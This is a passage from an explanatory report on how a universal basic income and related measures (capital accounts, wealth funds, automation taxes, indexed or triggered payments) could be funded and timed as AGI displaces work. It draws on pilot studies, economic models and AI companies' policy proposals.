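Differences between the recipients may explain some of the remaining variation. The German recipients lived alone and were not unemployed at the start, while many American recipients had a partner who could also cut back on work. Corinth and Mayhew found somewhat larger falls in work in pilots with more married people, but no clear link between the falls and the size of the payment. Nearly all the pilots also ran during the pandemic or the inflation that followed it, when other government payments and the job market were changing quickly.

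### What this implies for an economy with AGI

None of these payments was large, permanent and universal at once. People who expect payments to end after three years have good reason to keep their careers going. American lottery winners, whose gains last longer, earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, according to a study that Corinth and Mayhew cite. A national payment could also change what people think of those who don't work.

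The experiments also did not test the effects of the taxes needed to fund the payments. About 140,000 private donors paid for the German pilot, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. A government would have to raise the money, and if it taxed wages, it would weaken everyone's incentive to work. Most importantly, recipients in all these places could still find jobs, so the trials measured whether people with money choose to work less and could not measure what happens when employers stop hiring.

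That difference changes how much a fall in working hours matters. Someone who earns $25,000 a year and works 5 percent less produces about $1,250 less. If the same work were worth only $3,000, the loss would be $150, and the person would gain just as much free time. Where jobs are scarce, someone who leaves one may make room for someone else. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) suggests that in a permanent shortage of jobs, governments might even encourage earlier retirement and shorter working weeks.

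Partial automation is a harder case for unconditional payments. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, a universal payment large enough to support unemployed accountants would also go to electricians and nurses, whose labour is still scarce. Society would lose a lot if they worked less.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The gross cost of a UBI is the payment multiplied by the number of recipients. The United States has about 342 million residents, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of a $15,000 payment at more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

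If wages can't supply the money, non-labour income has to. US output was about $31 trillion in 2025. With a labour share of 60 percent, non-labour income was about $12.4 trillion, and the tax rate needed is

$4.1 trillion / $12.4 trillion = 33 percent.

This would come on top of existing taxes. The rate is also understated, because roughly $5 trillion of that income only replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. Excluding that $5 trillion, the rate is about 55 percent.

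Economic growth changes the funding calculation. An economy growing 18 percent a year for five years, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, becomes about 2.3 times larger. If total wages stay flat, all of the increase is non-labour income. The table also shows today's economy under the extreme 2030 scenario, with output 32.4 percent higher and a labour share of 45.2 percent. All amounts are in today's prices.

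| Economy | Non-labour income | Tax rate for $12,000 each | Tax rate for $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $12.4 trillion | 33% | 83% |
| Extreme 2030 scenario | $22.5 trillion | 18% | 46% |
| Five years of 18 percent growth | $52.3 trillion | 8% | 20% |

A basic income that people could live on would therefore require enormous tax rises today, but would be fairly cheap in Korinek and Suh's scenario. In the middle row, unemployment is already nearly 12 percent, yet paying everyone $30,000 would take almost half of all non-labour income.

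Growth would not fund the payment automatically, because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a federal tax rate of about 15 percent on the extra capital income that AI generates, compared with an average of 25.9 percent on the income of the richest fifth of households. They compare two scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity growth and the richest fifth receive the gains partly as wages. In the second, AI raises productivity growth by twice as much, but all the gains go to capital. Federal debt after 30 years is no lower in the second scenario than in the first.

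*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) models when profits from AI could pay for a UBI without new taxes. In the model, AI must become five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund a payment worth 11 percent of GDP, which is about $830 a month per person today. That threshold is further away than it sounds, because the model assumes the public receives 15 percent of the income from automated capital, and that income would therefore have to be at least 73 percent of GDP. If the public share rises to 33 percent, AI needs to be only about three times as productive as existing automation.

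### Net cost and the negative income tax

A UBI's gross cost exaggerates its burden, because many people would pay much of the money back in tax. Suppose one person earns nothing and another earns $100,000. The government gives each $12,000 and taxes the earner $24,000. Gross spending is $24,000, but only $12,000 moves from one person to the other.

A negative income tax could produce the same incomes by paying the first person $12,000 and taxing the second $12,000, with a public budget that looks half as big. But if the second person also loses their job, the government must pay both of them $12,000, as it would under the UBI, and has no worker left to tax. A negative income tax therefore costs less than a UBI while most people have jobs, but loses that advantage as jobs disappear. Under either scheme, the money must then come from the owners of the machines.

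Cutting existing benefits is another way to reduce the net cost, but it can hurt the people who need help most. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that a UBI would send much more of the money to people without children or disabilities, and to the middle class, than current programmes do.

Andrew Yang ran into these problems in his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He proposed a Freedom Dividend of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, mainly because he expected automation to destroy jobs. People on certain benefits would have had to choose between them and the dividend. The main new tax was a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay on what they add to a product's price and largely pass on to customers. Yang expected it to raise about $800 billion a year, against a gross cost of about $2.8 trillion. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research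 group, estimated that his full funding plan would cover less than half of the dividend's cost.

A VAT collects money from people who live on capital, but only when they spend it. Recipients also pay the tax when they spend their payments. If prices rose by the full 10 percent, $12,000 would buy what about $10,900 buys now.

### Cash or ownership

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay people partly in assets. Each year, the fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of private land, in cash, and divide the proceeds equally among all adult citizens. He estimated that each person could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade if company and land values roughly doubled.

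He later suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to part of a powerful AI system to use, sell or donate. If people received a fixed amount of AI output, it would lose value as AI became cheaper. A fixed share of all computing capacity would instead grow with the total.

The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, favours universal basic capital. *Universal Basic Capital*, by its founders, Berggruen and Gardels, argues that UBI redistributes income after the fact but leaves in place the cause of inequality, which is that owners' wealth grows faster than the economy. They think wealth would keep growing faster even if the economist David Autor is right that AI could help more people do expert work.

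Existing funds and proposals show how hard it is to start funding unconditional payments. Australia's and Singapore's large savings funds rely on contributions from employers or workers, so they remain tied to wages. A proposed 1 percent Californian tax on companies' revenue from personal data would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per resident. The federal Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, start eligible children with $1,000. At a 4 percent return, a person needs $300,000 in assets to receive $12,000 a year, which comes to about $100 trillion for the whole United States. Norway's $1.8 trillion oil fund holds roughly $300,000 per resident, though Norway spends the returns on public services.

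Why go to the trouble, if a tax could deliver the same money? Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, compare the proposals by how much control citizens get over the asset itself:

- Under a UBI, they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate its owners.
- A sovereign wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves.
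- Universal basic capital gives those rights to citizens directly.

Workers today can strike, which gives elites a reason to keep them content. If nobody needs their labour, they may have no way to stop a future government from ending the payments. As a safeguard, Trammell and Ho discuss "kill switches" that would let citizens shut down machines they own. They also give the counterargument that rich countries already support large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, and that people who wanted more control could buy shares with their UBI.

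Ownership also has some practical advantages. Dynan and colleagues note that a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, while selling public shares would meet more resistance. Companies try to reduce their taxes partly to pay shareholders more, so a public shareholder would gain from those efforts. But someone must pay for the shares. Borrowing to buy them is a bet on the stock market with public money, and much of the value of AI may build up in private companies before the public can invest.

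### Which taxes would last

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, examine which policies would keep working after full automation. Their production function is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)),

where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work, and AI is software. Thinking and hardware complement each other, so a shortage of either holds back output. Once software can do everything H does, thinking becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income going to hardware then approaches 100 percent, while the shares going to people and software approach zero.

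From this, Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that redistribute the ownership of capital, compute and robots, or the returns on them, can lastingly reduce inequality. Universal basic capital qualifies if people cannot sell or accumulate their stakes. A UBI funded by capital taxes also qualifies if the payments rise with capital income. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could raise money at first, but its tax base would shrink.

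The paper's summary also gives taxes on consumption, land and energy a weaker lasting effect, so the conclusion is less absolute than it sounds. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much any tax would raise. Its prediction for software assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI could keep charging far more than that, and a tax on its profits would then remain useful.

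Each of the main taxes has a serious drawback:

- **Capital.** A higher rate discourages investment, and owners can move their money abroad. The growth in the cost table depends on heavy investment, so a tax that deterred it would also reduce the income available to share.
- **Robots and compute.** Governments must decide what counts as a robot or an AI company, and firms will relabel or relocate what they can. One proposal would instead auction a limited number of permits to build robots and compute, and pay the proceeds to citizens. It would need close monitoring and agreement between countries.
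- **Consumption.** A constant rate does not discourage investment, but poorer people usually spend more of their income and so pay a larger share of it. The tax would also miss output that AI systems used for their own expansion.

Countries that own little AI would find unconditional payments harder to fund. If their workers lose wages to foreign systems, the profits go abroad, where an ordinary tax on domestic owners can't reach them. A levy on foreign companies' local sales could recover some of the money, but those sales would shrink if residents had little income. These countries might need transfers from richer ones, which a national UBI elsewhere would not provide.

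### A basic income and the incentive to automate

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that a UBI would not correct a market failure that makes firms automate too much. In their model, replacing a worker saves the firm s but reduces the whole industry's revenue by ℓ, because the worker buys less. With N competing firms, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

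Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm s, but the worker then spends less, which reduces sales across all N firms by a total of ℓ. Each firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss. If automation gets harder with each task at a rate k, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its work, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is (s − ℓ)/k. Suppose a worker costs $100, AI does the job for $30, and the lost spending is $35. With many competitors, firms then automate about twice as much as they would if they could agree to hold back, and both workers' incomes and firms' profits fall.

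A UBI supports workers' living standards but does not change a firm's incentive to automate, since people receive it whether or not the firm replaces them. Neither does a tax on capital income, which takes a share of profit without making automation less attractive relative to employment. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the firm imposes on others, fully corrects the incentive.

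The result depends on AI displacing workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. The lost spending is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or transfers replace. If η reached 1, the problem would disappear. Unemployment insurance or a negative income tax would therefore reduce the lost spending more directly than a UBI, because they pay more when someone loses a wage. The basic model also holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing these assumptions does not remove the excess automation.

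If an automation tax slows automation, it protects wages for longer. But it also delays the AI-driven growth that would lower the tax rate needed to fund a $30,000 basic income from 83 percent to 20 percent.

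## Whether to build the system before AGI or wait

If AI-driven growth would make a basic income much cheaper to fund, governments have a reason to wait. People who want governments to act now worry that if they wait, officials will need years to start payments, or the owners of AI will be powerful enough to refuse to fund them. In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers that included sixteen Nobel laureates published *We Must Act Now*, a statement Korinek helped organise. *We Must Act Now* called for urgent preparation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). But preparation could mean anything from replacing old payment software to sending everyone a monthly cheque, and the case for acting early is much stronger for some steps than for others.

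### How quickly governments can start paying people

Some forecasts put AGI two or three years away. Korinek and Juelfs note that the median American family's net worth covers about two years of income, and for many families much of that is home equity. If wages collapsed, a long delay in providing income support could ruin households that had been comfortable.

The pandemic record of US unemployment insurance is a bad sign. Anthropic (2026) notes in its Economic Policy Framework that many states still run the program on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. States took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

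Yet the pandemic also showed how fast a simpler payment can go out. Congress approved cheques of up to $1,200 a person in late March 2020, and the tax authority had sent about 160 million payments by early June. Officials did not have to check anyone's work history or job search, and they already had most people's details from tax returns. They had much more trouble finding the millions of people who don't file returns. A government could close that gap now, at little cost, without paying anyone a basic income. Poorer countries have further to go, since only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection.

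Ownership takes longer to build than a payment system. Anthropic wants every American to have a capital account, starting before job losses become visible, because investments need time to compound. But $1,000 invested at a 4 percent annual return grows to only about $1,125 in three years. If AGI comes that soon, the accounts would help little unless governments put in far more money or share prices soared. Anthropic concedes that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

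### Whether people would keep their bargaining power

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any sudden AI takeover. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to respond to the public. One loss can also lead to another. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer, spend some of the money lobbying for favourable rules, and then find it easier to replace more workers.

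The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson described the economic part of this process in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*. When machines imitate people, workers become easier to replace and lose the power to demand a share of what the machines produce. The trap is that, without this power, they also can't change the outcome. Like Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, Brynjolfsson wants developers to build AI that extends human abilities instead, though AGI would make that much harder.

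Some writers warn of an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that gets its revenue from oil can neglect schools and hospitals, since it does not need productive citizens. A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would have the same incentive, and it might not even need people to run the industry, as an oil state does.

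Oil states have a mixed record of sharing their wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource revenue per person and were both desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. AI could weaken that threat by making surveillance and policing much cheaper.

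Norway did best of all. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found its first big oil field in 1969, so it could wait until 1990 to set up its oil fund and until 1996 to make the first deposit. However, oil supplies only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and Norway still needs most of its people to work and pay tax. Its experience therefore doesn't show what happens to a democracy that needs hardly anyone's labour.

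Trammell and Ho think support for people without valuable labour could last. Rich taxpayers already pay their taxes partly because other people's taxes fund the courts that punish evasion, and this doesn't depend on the recipients doing anything useful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the gradual scenarios' assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If tens of millions of people lost their jobs while they could still vote, they might elect governments that slowed AI or taxed it heavily.

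The worry that workers will lose bargaining power is serious, but it is a weak argument for starting a UBI early because a later government could stop the payments. It is a better argument for strengthening elections and courts, and perhaps for giving people assets, while workers still have influence.

### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign binding commitments to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinary, for example above 1 percent of world output (now more than $1 trillion a year). Its reasoning is that the expected cost of such a promise is lower before a company knows whether it will win. Suppose ten companies each have an equal chance of becoming the one that earns $1 trillion. Promising now to give away 20 percent would cost each company $20 billion on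 average. Once a company has won, giving away that share costs $200 billion, and a winner that had promised nothing would have little reason to start.

No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI made a related commitment in 2019, when large profits were still distant. It capped investors' returns (at 100 times their money for the earliest ones) and reserved everything above the cap for its non-profit parent. By October 2025 it needed far more capital, and it restructured, dropping the cap and giving the non-profit a stake of about 26 percent instead.

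A legislature could in principle tax the winning companies later without their consent, but by then they would have much more money to spend on opposing the tax. Voluntary sharing also gets harder to agree on each year, because companies are less uncertain about which of them will win than they were in 2020.

### The case for waiting

Korinek and Juelfs concede that targeted benefits currently help people in need more efficiently than a basic income would. Paying every US resident $100 a month would cost about $410 billion a year. The same money would give roughly $950 a month to each of the 36 million Americans below the official poverty line. Korinek and Juelfs would keep that targeting for now but remove the work conditions, and this reform would not require a universal payment.

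Wages may also not collapse soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in labour force participation, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. However, median forecasts give little information about unlikely disasters, which people still insure against.

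Waiting would show which work AI takes over, how fast, and who earns the profits. Dynan and colleagues stress that speed matters because if demand for a skill falls slowly, older workers can retire and young people can train for something else, so fewer people lose a job. They conclude that policies that work across many scenarios are especially valuable. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank focused on inequality, is firmer. It argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* that uncertainty does not excuse failing to pass policies that can help workers today.

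An income support law passed before AGI might not last until AGI arrives. In 2021 the US government paid most families with children up to $300 a month per child, even if the parents earned nothing. Child poverty fell to a record low that year, yet Congress let the monthly payments lapse after six months.

### Are assets harder to take back?

Alaska has tested part of this question, and public ownership of a fund there did not guarantee residents an income from it. The state's constitution protects the capital of the Permanent Fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The fund kept its capital, while residents received about $1,000 each instead of about $2,000.

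Accounts in people's own names are probably safer, since a government has to take something from each owner, but Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts in 2008, moving close to $30 billion in savings into the state system. Owners can also sell their assets. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small number of investors ended up with much of the country's industry.

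Ownership therefore seems to make a reversal politically harder, but not impossible. It works best where courts protect property and the rules stop people from selling their stake in a bad year.

### A small payment that grows automatically

Korinek and Juelfs want governments to set up a modest UBI now and index it to non-labour income, so that it grows if AI shifts income from workers to owners. Starting now would let a country build and test the system while payments were still small. With indexing, politicians would not have to agree on each increase during a crisis.

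The details matter a great deal. Without AI, non-labour income would be about 40 percent of GDP. In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it is 54.8 percent of a GDP that is 32.4 percent larger, or

0.548 × 1.324 ≈ 0.73

of GDP without AI. A payment of $100 a month would therefore rise by a factor of 0.73/0.40, to about $181. Ordinary growth between now and 2030 would add perhaps another $15. An unemployed accountant could not live on that.

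The payment stays small because indexing it in proportion to non-labour income keeps the public's share of that income fixed. A payment starting at $100 a month sets that share at 3.3 percent, where it would stay even if machines did all the work. To reach $1,000 a month in the 2030 scenario, the payment would have to start at about $550, which would cost $2.3 trillion a year today. Even if the economy grew 18 percent a year and total wages stayed flat, a $100 payment would take about nine years to reach $1,000.

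Other rules give very different results:

| Rule for a payment that starts at $100 a month | Payment in the extreme 2030 scenario |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to GDP | $132 |
| Rises in proportion to non-labour income | $181 |
| Rises in proportion to unemployment, from 4.2 percent | $283 |
| Rises only if total wages fall | $100 |
| $100 plus an equal share of 30 percent of the extra non-labour income that AI generates | About $840 |

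The last rule costs just as little at first but gives the public a larger share of new capital income than of existing capital income. It would need a correspondingly high tax on the new income, which could discourage investment. Payments would also fall if profits fell, though a legislature could protect recipients by setting a minimum payment.

An alternative is to pass the law now but start payments only when a set trigger is met. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity, so that Congress could settle the plan before anyone knew whether the country would need it. The United States already has a trigger like this. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. According to Anthropic, its triggers can take effect late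 and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

Unemployment could also be the wrong thing to measure. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage falls until everyone who wants work can find it, so pay could drop by nearly two-thirds without any rise in unemployment. A trigger for AGI should therefore also respond to a measure of pay, such as the median worker's earnings.

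### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's framework uses unemployment as its main guide, though it tells governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share too. It combines work-based and unconditional support at every level of disruption:

| US unemployment | Help tied to work | Help that does not require a job |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff | Capital accounts, with a path to cover all working-age adults |
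| About 10 percent | Retraining, relocation help, higher payments for people who take jobs in shortage areas such as care | Longer unemployment insurance, then monthly payments for basic needs |
| Above historical peaks | Larger wage insurance, public investment in care and community jobs | Benefits that move towards a common floor; possibly UBI or a public wealth fund |

New graduates who had searched for work without success would also receive the payments for basic needs, because unemployment insurance doesn't cover people with no earnings record. If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace at which firms replace workers, provided they apply to all firms. It expects to phase out some of the earlier measures if human labour permanently loses value, because those measures could entrench the link between income and jobs.

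The top level may start too late, because the 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme 2030 scenario would not count as unprecedented. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the top level, where the case for separating income support from jobs is strongest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a large UBI might be only a small part of the answer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he supported progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies. He also suggested that rich companies might keep paying employees long after their work had lost its economic value. Employees would no longer have to work for this income, but anyone who had never been hired would not receive it.

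In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) of Google DeepMind assess eleven policies on criteria including welfare, democratic power, feasibility and whether a policy would hold up across different futures. Another DeepMind research paper with the same title compares 24 measures using an automated multi-agent system, and recommends a negative income tax supported by targeted industrial policy. The automated comparison organises arguments, but is much weaker evidence than a trial. Still, a negative income tax has an advantage over an index or a trigger, because it would respond to a wage collapse even if everyone still had a job. However, as Korinek and Juelfs point out, officials find capital income much harder to verify than wages, so the income test would become less reliable as more income came from capital.

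AI companies have a large stake in which of these ideas governments adopt. Help that starts only after unemployment rises lets them deploy AI now and pay later. Anthropic wants the capital accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies, which would give millions of voters a reason to oppose taxes on AI profits. But Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) backed serious study of taxes on computing power and AI output, while acknowledging that they would reduce the company's revenue and profit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* committed $350 million to economic research and a fellowship programme, which is less than a thousandth of the yearly cost of a UBI of $100 a month.

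*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that AI companies can design a new social contract in advance, however generous they are. Powerful groups have usually shared wealth because the people affected forced them to, and the public has not yet decided what it wants. This is a good reason not to let the companies write the law, but a weaker reason for governments to delay, because the public may find it harder to force anyone to share wealth once its work is no longer needed.

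### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have discussed the problem much more than they have legislated on it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed payments to Americans in response to AI. UBI was not British government policy in January 2026, but Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, told the *Financial Times* that month that the country might need some form of it, along with lifelong retraining, to soften the loss of whole industries.

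Democrats won control of the US Congress in November 2026 after a campaign that focused partly on affordability. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), appeared within weeks, so a serious proposal for unconditional payments would meet organised opposition.

No country appears to have passed a law to pay people when AI displaces them from work. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state with about 40,000 people, began a national basic income in late 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. It pays each resident citizen about $200 every three months from a trust fund that the United States helped finance, partly as compensation for nuclear tests.
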